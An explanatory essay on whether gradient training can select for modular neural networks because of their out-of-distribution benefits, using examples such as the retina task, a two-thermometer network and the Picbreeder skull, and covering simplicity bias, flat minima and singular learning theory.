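# Whether out-of-distribution benefits of modularity can shape what gradient training selects

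## Modularity, training loss and data outside the training distribution

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that interact much within themselves and little with each other. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes it in living things at many scales, from organ systems through organs, tissues and cells to proteins. Engineers build it in because it lets them replace one component without redesigning the others. It is less clear how modular artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are. People choose a network's overall layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers that determine how it behaves, and researchers have to investigate afterwards whether the result has parts in any useful sense.

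Many researchers expect modular networks to perform better than non-modular ones on data unlike their training data. Salatiello, for example, argues that current systems still struggle with unfamiliar inputs and new combinations of familiar skills, and that specialised modules are a promising remedy. The studies Salatiello cites for these struggles date from 2018 to 2024, so they describe older models than today's. Even if modularity does help in these cases, it is unclear whether training would produce a modular network, because training uses only the training data and the advantage appears only outside it.

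### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons or nodes. Each node takes in numbers from other nodes, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights and biases, usually written together as θ, determine the network's output f_θ(x) on input x.

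Training starts from a more or less random θ and looks for a better one. "Better" means a lower training loss, which is the average error on the training examples plus any penalty the designers have added:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + R(θ)

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, ℓ measures how wrong the output is, and R is the penalty, for instance on large weights. Many training runs don't use R.

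Gradient descent lowers this number by small repeated steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. If raising some weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, its entry in the gradient is 0.2, and with η = 0.1 the step lowers that weight by 0.02. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

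Much of the older work on modularity uses genetic algorithms instead of gradient training. These algorithms keep a population of networks, mutate them at random and let the higher-scoring ones leave more copies. Which networks survive still depends on their scores on a fixed set of inputs.

### Held-out data and out-of-distribution data

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. A network can memorise its training examples, so researchers hold some examples back from training and test the network on those. The held-out examples come from the same distribution, so the network's error on them estimates its average error over that distribution.

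Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are inputs that the training distribution never or almost never produces. For a network trained on daytime photographs of one city, other photographs from the same collection are held-out data, and pictures of a snowstorm at night are OOD. A good held-out score doesn't guarantee good performance on the snowstorm pictures, because they have no weight, or almost no weight, in the average that the score estimates. An input can also be OOD if its parts are all familiar but their combination is new. Handling such inputs correctly is called compositional generalisation, and it is where people most often expect modules to help.

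### The retina task

One toy problem is small enough to show all of this by hand. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) uses it and traces it through studies of evolving networks back to 2005. The version in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) has eight inputs, each on or off, like the pixels of a small retina, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible input patterns. Four pixels form the left half and four the right. Certain patterns on the left count as an "object", and a slightly different set counts on the right. The target is "left AND right": the output should be true only when both halves contain an object.

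In a modular solution, one group of nodes connects only to the left pixels and computes a number a, which is +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there is none. A second group does the same on the right and produces b. A final node computes a + b − 1, which is positive only when both are +1. If the target changes from "left AND right" to "left OR right", only the final node's bias has to change, from −1 to +1.

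As a simple example of a mixed solution, suppose that two patterns count as objects on the left (L1 and L2) and two on the right (R1 and R2), so that four pairs should give "true". A network could have four nodes, each connected to all eight pixels and active for exactly one pair, and a final node that is active whenever any of the four is. Its outputs match those of the modular network on all 256 inputs, but no node is active exactly when there is an object on the left. Switching to OR requires new detectors, because L1 beside an empty right half activates none of these nodes. Evolved mixed networks are usually messier, with nodes that combine pixels from both halves in ways that can't be described briefly.

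The two designs can give different outputs on unfamiliar data. Suppose the training distribution never pairs L2 with R2. The modular network can still learn to detect L2 from its appearances with R1, and R2 from its appearances with L1, so it outputs "true" for the missing pair. A pair-detecting network that never acquired the fourth detector outputs "false". Both networks score perfectly on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution, which also never contains the pair.

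In the experiment by Clune and colleagues, every network receives all 256 patterns, so no input is OOD, and the experimenters can only present something unfamiliar by changing the target, for example to left OR right. They also searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost, and found networks with perfect scores throughout that space. The search was a guided sample of the about 10⁹⁰ different networks that 129 weights and biases allow, but the perfect networks it found show that a perfect score on the task is compatible with very different amounts of modularity.

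### Structural modularity and the measure Q

One way to tell the two designs apart from the trained network alone is to measure structural modularity, which is the modularity of the connections, as determined from the weights. The standard measure is Q, which comes from the study of networks in general, including networks of friendships and web pages.

The obvious idea would be to divide the nodes into groups so that as few connections as possible run between groups. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why that fails: putting every node into a single group gives zero connections between groups and no information. A good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. So Q is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share to expect if the same nodes kept their numbers of connections but the connections ran at random:

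Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j have a connection and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of connections node i has, m is the total number of connections, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 when the two nodes are in the same group and 0 when they are not. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, use an equivalent form that is easier to work out on paper:

Q = Σ_c [ l_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

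with l_c the number of connections inside group c and d_c the sum of its nodes' connection counts. Take a network with 20 connections, nine inside the left group, nine inside the right and two between them. Each group contributes 9/20 − (20/40)² = 0.2, so Q = 0.4. With five inside each group and ten between, Q = 0.

Q can range from −1/2 to 1, but its maximum depends on the number of groups. For two equal groups the maximum is 0.5, so 0.4 is a high score in that case. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* reports that networks with strong group structure typically score from about 0.3 to 0.7, and that grouping algorithms always return some division, even of a completely random network. A Q value therefore needs to be compared with the Q of a random network.

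The more serious weakness is that a neural network isn't a plain graph. Computing Q requires a rule for turning weights into connections, such as taking their absolute values, but a weight is a poor proxy for communication. A node may have large incoming weights but a bias so negative that no input activates it. Two strong connections can also cancel each other exactly. Q counts all of these as communication between parts, even though no information passes.

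### Functional modularity

The other way to look for modules is to remove one part and see whether this harms one ability and spares the others. This tests for functional modularity, meaning that different parts do different work. Neuroscientists ask for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs ability A but not B, and damage to a second region impairs B but not A. In the modular retina network, deleting the left group destroys the detection of left objects and leaves b as accurate as before.

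Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structural modularity guarantees functional specialisation. They used two densely wired sub-networks of 100 neurons each, and gave each sub-network its own image of a handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This requires the sub-networks to exchange a single bit. The experimenters set the fraction p of possible connections between the sub-networks that were present, which fixes the structural modularity score at Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p). They then measured in three ways how far each sub-network had specialised in its own digit.

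At Q = 0.35, well over half of the maximum, they found little or no specialisation. Two of the measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. This is less surprising given that Q = 0.35 corresponds to p of about 0.18, or some 1,760 connections in each direction, for a task that needs one bit. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) adds that signals also travel by routes of several steps, which Q leaves out, and that structural modules do separate work only if those routes also stay within the module boundaries.

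A network can also have separate functional modules without having separate groups of neurons. For example, a retina network could have one node that computes a + b and another that computes a − b. Each node depends on both halves of the retina, so deleting either node damages both abilities. But half the sum of the two nodes is a, and half their difference is b. The modules exist as directions (subspaces) in the space of the network's activity, and no single neuron lines up with them.

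Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether two unrelated tasks could be separated inside networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks. One task required a response opposite to a stimulus, and the other required judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for a transformation of the network's activity that would put each task into its own coordinates, set one block of coordinates to zero, transformed the activity back and measured how much performance on each task fell. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing sets of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Allowing a rotation raised the score to 0.37, and allowing a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. Networks with the softplus activation function scored between 0.59 and 0.73 with all three methods. However, Saha and colleagues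 knew which two tasks to separate and trained the transformation to separate them, which isn't possible for someone inspecting an unfamiliar network for abilities that nobody has listed.

### The selection theorems project

The question about training and modularity took its present shape in 2022, in a project at the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research AI safety problems. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) describes the project as research into how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. John Wentworth mentored the team. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about which internal structures a selection process, such as natural selection or gradient training, will favour across a broad class of environments. The team had a puzzle about modularity but no such theorem.

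Organisms are modular. Wentworth's earlier essay *Evolution of Modularity* cites proteins whose subunits keep working when fused to other proteins, and single genes that can be manipulated to turn a fly's antennae into legs. Networks that evolve in simulation mostly aren't modular, even on problems that divide neatly. When Clune and colleagues selected retina networks for performance alone, over 25,000 generations and 50 separate runs, the median modularity score (Q) was 0.18 and no run ended with the left and right inputs in different modules, though adding a penalty for connections changed that. In simulated gene networks, Qin and colleagues could often take a high-scoring network with many connections between its modules, delete all of those connections by hand and get a higher score. They couldn't fully explain why the genetic algorithm had missed this improvement.

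Gradient-trained networks fall somewhere in between. The softplus networks of Saha and colleagues divided into specialised neurons without being explicitly trained to. But Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that the clusters in pre-trained models are highly enmeshed. When they added a loss term that penalised interaction between clusters, the resulting models needed smaller circuits (the parts of the network a task uses) but showed no more task specialisation than before.

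AI safety researchers care about the answer because they want trained systems to be decomposable, with parts that a person can identify, understand and change separately. Nobody can understand billions of weights at once, so people have to inspect a network piece by piece. Errors are also easier to correct in a decomposable network. If the modular retina network gets L2 wrong, the mistake is in the left group and one repair fixes it. In the pair-detecting network, someone would have to find and edit every detector that involves L2, and missing one would leave the error in place for that pair only. Modularity doesn't guarantee that people can understand each part, since a cleanly separated part may still compute something for which they have no concept. Tests like those described above work only on existing networks, so predicting whether future systems will be decomposable requires knowing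 which features of training produce modular structure.

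## Why an advantage on unseen data produces no gradient

Suppose that modular networks handle unfamiliar data better than mixed ones. This advantage does not itself make training more likely to find them, because gradient descent computes every step from the training examples and the advantage concerns other examples.

### The argument

1. Four things fix the final weights: the starting weights, the training data, the loss and the algorithm (including its learning rate, the number of steps and the random numbers that sort the examples into batches).
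2. OOD data are not part of any of the four.
3. So someone could replace the OOD data with completely different data, rerun the training and get the same final weights.
4. If a benefit on OOD data were among the causes of the final weights, then replacing those data so as to remove the benefit would change the weights in at least some cases.
5. So a benefit on OOD data is not among the causes of the final weights.

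Removing a cause doesn't always change the effect. If two people throw stones at a window and either stone alone would break it, the window still breaks if one is taken away. That exception doesn't apply to out-of-distribution data, because they have no causal path to the weights.

OOD data stay out of training by definition if the training distribution never produces them, but people can work around this. A designer who expects snow can add snowstorm photographs to the training set or choose an architecture that suits them. A company can train several networks and keep the one that does best on new data. In these cases the expected benefit influences the result through a person's decision, but the gradient steps within each run still don't depend on it. If a system keeps learning after release, every new input that enters the loss becomes training data.

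In the retina task, the pair-detecting network's mistake on the missing pair (L2 with R2) does not add to the training loss. If this network and the modular one both match all their training targets exactly, the squared error and its gradient are zero for both, so training does not change either network's weights.

The same reasoning applies to held-out data from the training distribution. Those examples don't enter the gradient either, so accuracy on them isn't a cause of the weights. Yet trained networks often do well on them, because the training and held-out examples come from the same distribution. Training can therefore produce a useful property, but something other than its usefulness has to explain it. The shared distribution explains held-out accuracy, whereas no such general link exists for OOD accuracy.

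### A network with two inputs

A network with two weights and no hidden nodes is small enough to follow through a whole run. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁. One can think of two thermometers in the same room, where the task is to report the first. During training they always agree, so x₂ = x₁, and the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁. If x₁ has mean zero and variance 1, the average squared error is

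L(w) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

This is zero whenever the two weights add up to 1, that is, for every w = (a, 1 − a). The training loss is the same whether the network uses only the first thermometer (a = 1), only the second (a = 0), or any mixture of the two.

Now suppose that after training somebody wires the second thermometer backwards, so that x₂ = −x₁. The output becomes (2a − 1)x₁ and the squared error is

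((2a − 1)x₁ − x₁)² = 4(1 − a)²x₁²

With a = 1 the network is still always right. With a = 1/2 it outputs zero whatever the temperature, and with a = 0 it outputs the exact opposite of the correct answer.

The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent finds. Both entries of the gradient are 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so each step changes the two weights by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. From w = (0, 0) with learning rate η = 0.1, the first three steps lead to (0.2, 0.2), (0.32, 0.32) and (0.392, 0.392), and the weights converge to (1/2, 1/2). A run that starts from (s₁, s₂) ends at a = (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, so it reaches the robust solution only if w₁ exceeds w₂ by 1 at the start. The calculation doesn't use the second thermometer's later readings, so the run would have been identical if that thermometer had later read five times too high, or kept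 working, instead of reading backwards.

Things change if the training data contain some sign of the problem. Let the second thermometer be slightly noisy during training, so that x₂ = x₁ + ε, where ε is independent of x₁ and has mean zero and variance σ². The loss is then

L(w) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + σ²w₂²

For w = (a, 1 − a) this equals (1 − a)²σ², so only a = 1 now has zero loss. Gradient descent converges to a = 1, but slowly. At η = 0.1, the sum of the weights approaches 1 within about ten steps. After that, each step shrinks w₂ by a fraction of roughly ησ² when σ² is small (ησ²/2 if the loss includes a factor of ½). Halving w₂ from 1/2 to 1/4 takes about 700 steps with σ² = 0.01 and about 70,000 with σ² = 0.0001. With no noise, it never happens.

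Rare examples of the fault work in the same way. If the second thermometer is backwards in a fraction p of the training examples, the loss for w = (a, 1 − a) is 4p(1 − a)², and each step reduces the remaining distance to a = 1 by a fraction 4pη. If p = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the distance halves about every 1,700 steps. The definition of OOD has to say "never or almost never" because rare inputs still contribute to the gradient in proportion to how often they occur. A run that stops early will have moved only part of the way to a = 1.

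An experiment in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows how the proportions of training examples affect what an image classifier learns. The researchers added to each image an extra channel, unrelated to the image's content, whose pixels were either all on or all off. In the control set, every image appeared twice, once with the channel agreeing with the correct label and once with it disagreeing, so the channel was useless for predicting the label. They made the second set by repeating some of these examples so that agreement became more common than disagreement, which let a classifier use the channel as a shortcut. Both sets held the same distinct images, and a classifier that ignored the channel would have done equally well on either. Networks trained by gradient descent still relied more on the channel when they were trained on the second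 set.

Researchers call a problem underspecified when many solutions fit the training data about equally well (see D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The thermometer problem is an extreme case. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for exposing underspecification in larger models by training several that perform similarly on the training distribution and differently outside it. The number of such models one can train gives an idea of how far the solution is from unique. The paper therefore warns against choosing a model for OOD use by its held-out score alone.

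### Two networks that draw the same skull

A single test with the second thermometer reversed would distinguish the robust network from the others. In other cases, no test of outputs would help. The best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a pixel's coordinates (x, y and distance from the centre) as inputs and output that pixel's colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the parents' networks to produce the next 15. The site set no target. One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull.

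Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared this network with one produced by gradient training. They first converted the Picbreeder network into an ordinary layered network that computed the same function. Then they kept the layers, randomized the weights and trained the network to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps and minimized the mean squared error over all the pixels of a 256 × 256 picture. They call this SGD, but it is plain gradient descent because every batch contained every pixel. The trained network's picture looks the same as the original.

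Since the inputs are positions in the picture, the picture shows everything the network does across that range. A similar picture can show how active each hidden node is at each position. In the Picbreeder network, these hidden pictures are orderly. Left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, the whole network has only 24 different patterns, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the two sides don't become symmetric until the output layer. The 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of many more patterns, including fine-grained textures that don't resemble a skull.

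Kumar and colleagues then did what they call weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time over a range and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes how far the skull's mouth opens and another makes it wink. Most sweeps leave a recognisable, symmetric skull. In the SGD network, the sweeps distort the picture and almost always break the symmetry. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder showed the same contrast with their SGD counterparts. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Gradient training also produced disorderly networks when they used only ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

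The orderly solution, the Picbreeder weights, was in the space that gradient descent searched, because the two networks have the same layers. Those weights have a training loss of exactly zero, since the target picture is that network's own output. No other weights could have scored better, yet training ended up with different ones. Supplying the evolved wiring was not enough to find them. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original, sparser Picbreeder architecture from random weights, all three attempts got stuck before they reproduced the skull.

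From these results, Kumar and colleagues proposed the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. It says that deep networks trained for one specific objective, typically with SGD, tend to develop internal representations that are both fractured and entangled. Fractured means that information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled means that behaviours that ought to be independent affect one another. The pair-detecting retina network has both faults, because it spreads L2 over several detectors and each detector mixes the two halves. Kumar and colleagues call the ideal a unified factored representation, and say that a well-factored one should resemble a modular decomposition of the behaviour. Other researchers have since taken up the hypothesis and designed penalties to prevent the problem.

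The three pictures prove that networks with the same outputs can have very different internal structures, though one pair of networks would be enough to prove that. They are much weaker evidence about what gradient training tends to produce. The networks are tiny, and whether a sweep is "meaningful" is judged by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to display, aiming to show both methods at their best, and published the full set. The targets are also unusual, since each is a picture that a tidy network is already known to generate. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and say that SGD need not always have this result.

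Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that minimising average training error systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, because training on observations alone puts little or no pressure on a network to match the causal structure behind them. The paper offers a mathematical framework and leaves experiments to future work. Its claim is stronger than the numbered argument above, which removes one reason to expect modular networks but gives no reason to expect entangled ones.

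### Whether the skull network only looks disorderly

One objection to the skull comparison is that the SGD network may look disordered only because of how it was examined. It might contain separate features for the mouth and the eyes, each spread over many nodes. Rotating the coordinates might reveal these features, as it partly did for the tasks in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues reply with two experiments. First, they recomputed each layer's hidden pictures using principal component analysis, which replaces the nodes with the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. This made the SGD network look slightly more orderly, but it remained far less orderly than the Picbreeder network. Second, they swept random combinations of weights instead of single ones, which amounts to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The Picbreeder skull still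 changed in meaningful ways, while the SGD skull still lost its coherent shape.

If every feature in a layer is the same on the left and the right, so is every weighted sum of those features. Rotating the layer only produces such sums, so the SGD network's asymmetric nodes can't be a rotated version of a fully symmetric layer. At most, some directions in the SGD network's layer are symmetric even though its nodes are not.

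The reply is less convincing for the separation of parts, such as eyes from mouth. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that principal components are only one choice of coordinates. Sampling random directions is a poor way to find a few special ones, because a random direction in a layer with many nodes mixes nearly everything. Kumar and colleagues report no targeted search like the one Saha and colleagues used. So the sweeps are good evidence that the SGD network responds badly to typical changes to its weights, but weaker evidence that it has no separable parts.

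### Accuracy on new inputs and adaptability

The two skull networks are equally accurate across the picture itself, but a small change to the Picbreeder network can produce another plausible skull. The common claim that modular networks "cope better with new situations" therefore conflates two properties. OOD accuracy is how well a network does on unfamiliar inputs with its current weights, as when the modular retina network gives the right answer for the missing pair. Adaptability is how easily a person or further training can change the network to meet a new target, as when changing a single bias turns "left AND right" into "left OR right". A test on new inputs can measure OOD accuracy but may miss adaptability completely.

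The argument about gradients also applies to adaptability, with later changes of target taking the place of OOD data. The gradient is the slope of the current loss, so it depends on how small changes to the weights would affect that loss. It has no term for how fast the loss on a future target picture would fall from the same starting point.

The sweeps are also indirect evidence of adaptability. They show what happens when one weight changes, but Kumar and colleagues did not retrain the two networks on a second picture to see which learned it faster. The orderly network would very likely have an advantage on a related picture, such as a skull with its mouth open, but the outcome on an unrelated picture is much harder to guess.

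### Selection for and selection of

An OOD benefit doesn't cause training to favour anything, but networks that have the benefit may still come out of training for another reason. Philosophers of biology distinguish *selection for* a trait from *selection of* it. As Sober (2008) defines the terms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait requires only that the organisms with it are fitter on average than those without it, for whatever reason. The standard example is a sieve with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles fall through, so there is selection of redness, but the sieve selects for roundness because the marbles pass through on account of their shape.

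The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that the distinction breaks down when two traits always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and if every animal that does one does the other, nothing in natural selection distinguishes the two traits. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that separating the traits can show which one matters. An experimenter could stop the heart from pumping but keep the noise, then muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and see which change harms the animal. Biologists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together.

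A gradient run has no population of organisms, so the terms apply only by analogy. Training selects for a property if the property causes the weights to move towards it or stay there. The separation test is easy to adapt. Altering the OOD data is like muffling the heart and leaves the final weights unchanged, while altering the training data is like stopping the pump and can change them.

Both kinds of selection occur in the noisy thermometer example. Training moves towards a = 1 because the noise in x₂ raises the training loss, so it selects for ignoring the second thermometer. The trained network also copes when somebody wires that thermometer backwards. There is selection of this robustness but not for it, since it would have arisen even if nobody had ever reversed the wiring.

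Modularity might itself lower the training loss or speed up learning, in which case training would select for it, though not because of anything that happens later. Or it might accompany some other property that training favours. Modularity and OOD performance could also be linked by a shared cause. For example, if objects on the left and right of the retina occur independently of each other, that independence could make separate detectors easier to learn during training and keep them useful afterwards. But the link needs checking in each case because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* points out, a model can score well on OOD data by accident when the training data leave many solutions open.

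### Lineages that outlast others

Natural selection also acts on present success, yet organisms seem to be good at adapting to new conditions, an ability called evolvability. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) contrast evolution with machine learning on this point, arguing that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a "qualitatively unknown future". This contrast raises the question of what evolution has that a gradient run lacks.

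Competition between lineages is part of the answer. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey kept four populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, each with eight lineages, for three years. They required the lineages to switch back and forth, by mutation, between a type that makes cellulose and a type that doesn't. When a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, it died out and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it. In one population, a lineage evolved a stretch of repeated DNA in a regulatory gene that made mutations at that spot about 10,000 times more frequent, and those mutations switched the cells between the two types. As switching through this repeat became more common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per transition. Two other populations became more mutable throughout their genomes, and the fourth died out at the 48th transition.

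In this experiment, selection did favor the ability to adapt, since lineages without it disappeared. That selection depended on the same two challenges recurring. Barnett and colleagues write that selection on individuals is "blind" to future contingencies, and that a history of repeated encounters explains the apparent foresight. So even here, a benefit could shape the outcome only after it had already occurred. An ability that helped lineages through past surprises may also help with a new kind of surprise, but the new benefit would again be a by-product of selection rather than something selected for.

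Faster adaptation can also determine which lineage wins when no experimenter alternates the challenges. *Parallel and Divergent Evolutionary Solutions* describes earlier work on two *E. coli* lineages that lived side by side. When researchers took bacteria from both lineages at the same time point and let them evolve again, those from the eventual winner repeatedly adapted faster than those from the eventual loser.

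A single gradient run keeps one set of weights and overwrites it at each step. When the thermometer network sits at a = 1/2, no other network at a = 1 can replace it once the wires are reversed, and training has finished by then anyway. Picbreeder did have competing networks, and those whose mutated offspring looked interesting got more descendants because visitors kept choosing the offspring. The ancestors of the skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull. Evolution towards a fixed target doesn't seem to have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same family of evolutionary algorithm, given a finished Picbreeder image as its goal and no human selection, produced networks with far more nodes and connections than the originals. On that evidence, the lack of a fixed goal may matter more than the difference between evolution and gradients.

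Populations can acquire one kind of robustness even when nothing in their surroundings changes. If two organisms are equally fit, the one that keeps working after more mutations leaves more working offspring. *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* calls this "second-order" selection, to distinguish it from selection on fitness itself. Some training algorithms, such as evolution strategies, have a similar effect. Evolution strategies train networks without computing the gradient directly. They score many slightly altered copies of the current weights and adjust the weights to improve the average score. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports that networks trained this way to make a simulated humanoid walk withstood changes to their weights much better than equally good networks trained with a genetic algorithm or a standard gradient-based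 method. This fits the numbered argument, because the algorithm itself creates the altered copies and uses their scores on the training task in every update.

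## How gradient training chooses among solutions with equal loss

When many weight settings have the same training loss, gradient training reaches some of them far more often than others, a tendency called implicit bias. This bias doesn't depend on OOD data, so the argument about OOD benefits doesn't rule it out. If it favored modular weights, training would produce modular networks even though their OOD benefits played no part. The main reason to hope for this is that modular solutions seem simple, and gradient training has a simplicity bias, meaning it tends to find simple functions.

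### Simple functions fill more of weight space

Many different weight settings of a network compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others, so random weights produce those functions far more often. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled ten billion random weight settings of a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU nodes and one on/off output. Seven inputs give 128 input patterns, and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Some functions kept recurring in the sample, although it would almost certainly have contained no repeats if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the results implies that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

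The frequent functions were simple. To measure this, one can write a function as the string of its 128 outputs and compress the string. The compressed length K(f) stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, which is impossible to compute in general. The probability P(f) of hitting a function f then obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Every extra 1/a bits of complexity halves the highest probability the function can have. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the weights with zero training error almost uniformly. On that assumption it mostly finds simple functions because they take up most of the room.

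*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often trained networks converge on a given function with how often that function appears among random weight settings that fit the same training data. The two probabilities agreed well, which suggests that most of the bias toward certain functions comes from the architecture rather than from SGD.

Some other feature of the networks could still have explained their good results, since nobody had been able to vary the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias in networks with tanh nodes by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks with strong and weak bias on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the strong bias did much better when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it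 was very complex.

The weakly biased networks still favoured simple functions, making the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. The strong bias almost exactly cancels that growth, but under the weak one, complex functions are still more likely overall.

### A simple function with a mixed implementation

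These results are about functions, but modularity is a property of weights. The modular and pair-detecting retina networks give the same output on all 256 patterns, so they compute the same function, with the same K(f). The probability P(f) adds up the volume of every weight setting that computes the function, and the theory doesn't determine how that total divides between modular and mixed settings. The same problem applies to the two skull networks, which draw the same picture with very different internal structures.

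Simplicity could matter more if the training data leave out the pair L2 with R2, because the candidates are then different functions. One is "(L1 or L2) and (R1 or R2)". The other has a longer description because it must make an exception for the missing pair. A bias towards simple functions favours the first, which also gives the correct output for the missing pair. But a mixed network with all four pair detectors computes the same function, so simplicity bias could produce the OOD accuracy that people expect from modules without producing modules.

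An account of implicit bias can predict that training favours modular weights only if it distinguishes between weight settings that compute the same function. Accounts based on flatness and on singular learning theory both do this.

### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Flatness is usually measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. Part of the intuition is that weights in a flat region can be specified with fewer digits. Wu and colleagues strengthened the case in 2017. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, the experiment used extra "attack" data to raise a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%, and the error closely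 followed a measure of flatness.

SGD might find flat regions because randomly chosen batches add noise to the weight updates, and a network with noisy updates is more likely to stay in a wide basin than in a narrow one. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) works out when this noise would make SGD sample from the Bayesian posterior, which favours minima with more evidence (roughly, a low loss over a large volume). The noise would need to have one particular strength, the same in every direction and everywhere in weight space. There is no reason to expect real gradient noise to meet these conditions exactly.

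Curvature is also an unreliable measure of flatness, because it can change even when the network's outputs don't. Take a chain of two weights with one ReLU node between them, so that the output for a positive input x is w₂w₁x, and let the correct answer be x. If x² averages 1, the mean squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². At any minimum, the curvature is zero along the valley of minima and 2(w₁² + w₂²) across it. The curvature across the valley is 4 at w = (1, 1) and about 200 at w = (10, 0.1), although both settings give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. A claim about flatness therefore needs a measure that stays the same when one weight is multiplied by a positive constant and the other is divided by it.

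Even with a good measure, flatness would favour modular networks only if their minima were flatter than those of mixed networks. We can't tell from the skull networks whether they are. Sweeping the weights of the Picbreeder network changes its skull in recognisable ways, such as making it wink, but flatness depends only on how much the error grows, and a wink moves pixel values away from the target just as a smear does.

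### The learning coefficient λ

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is less than ε above its value at the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and loss w², this region is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so λ = ½. With loss w⁴, the interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, and λ = ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

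If each weight that matters adds a squared term to the loss, λ is half the number of those weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues therefore call 2λ the effective parameter count in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A network with a low λ is highly degenerate, meaning that many nearby weight settings do the same thing.

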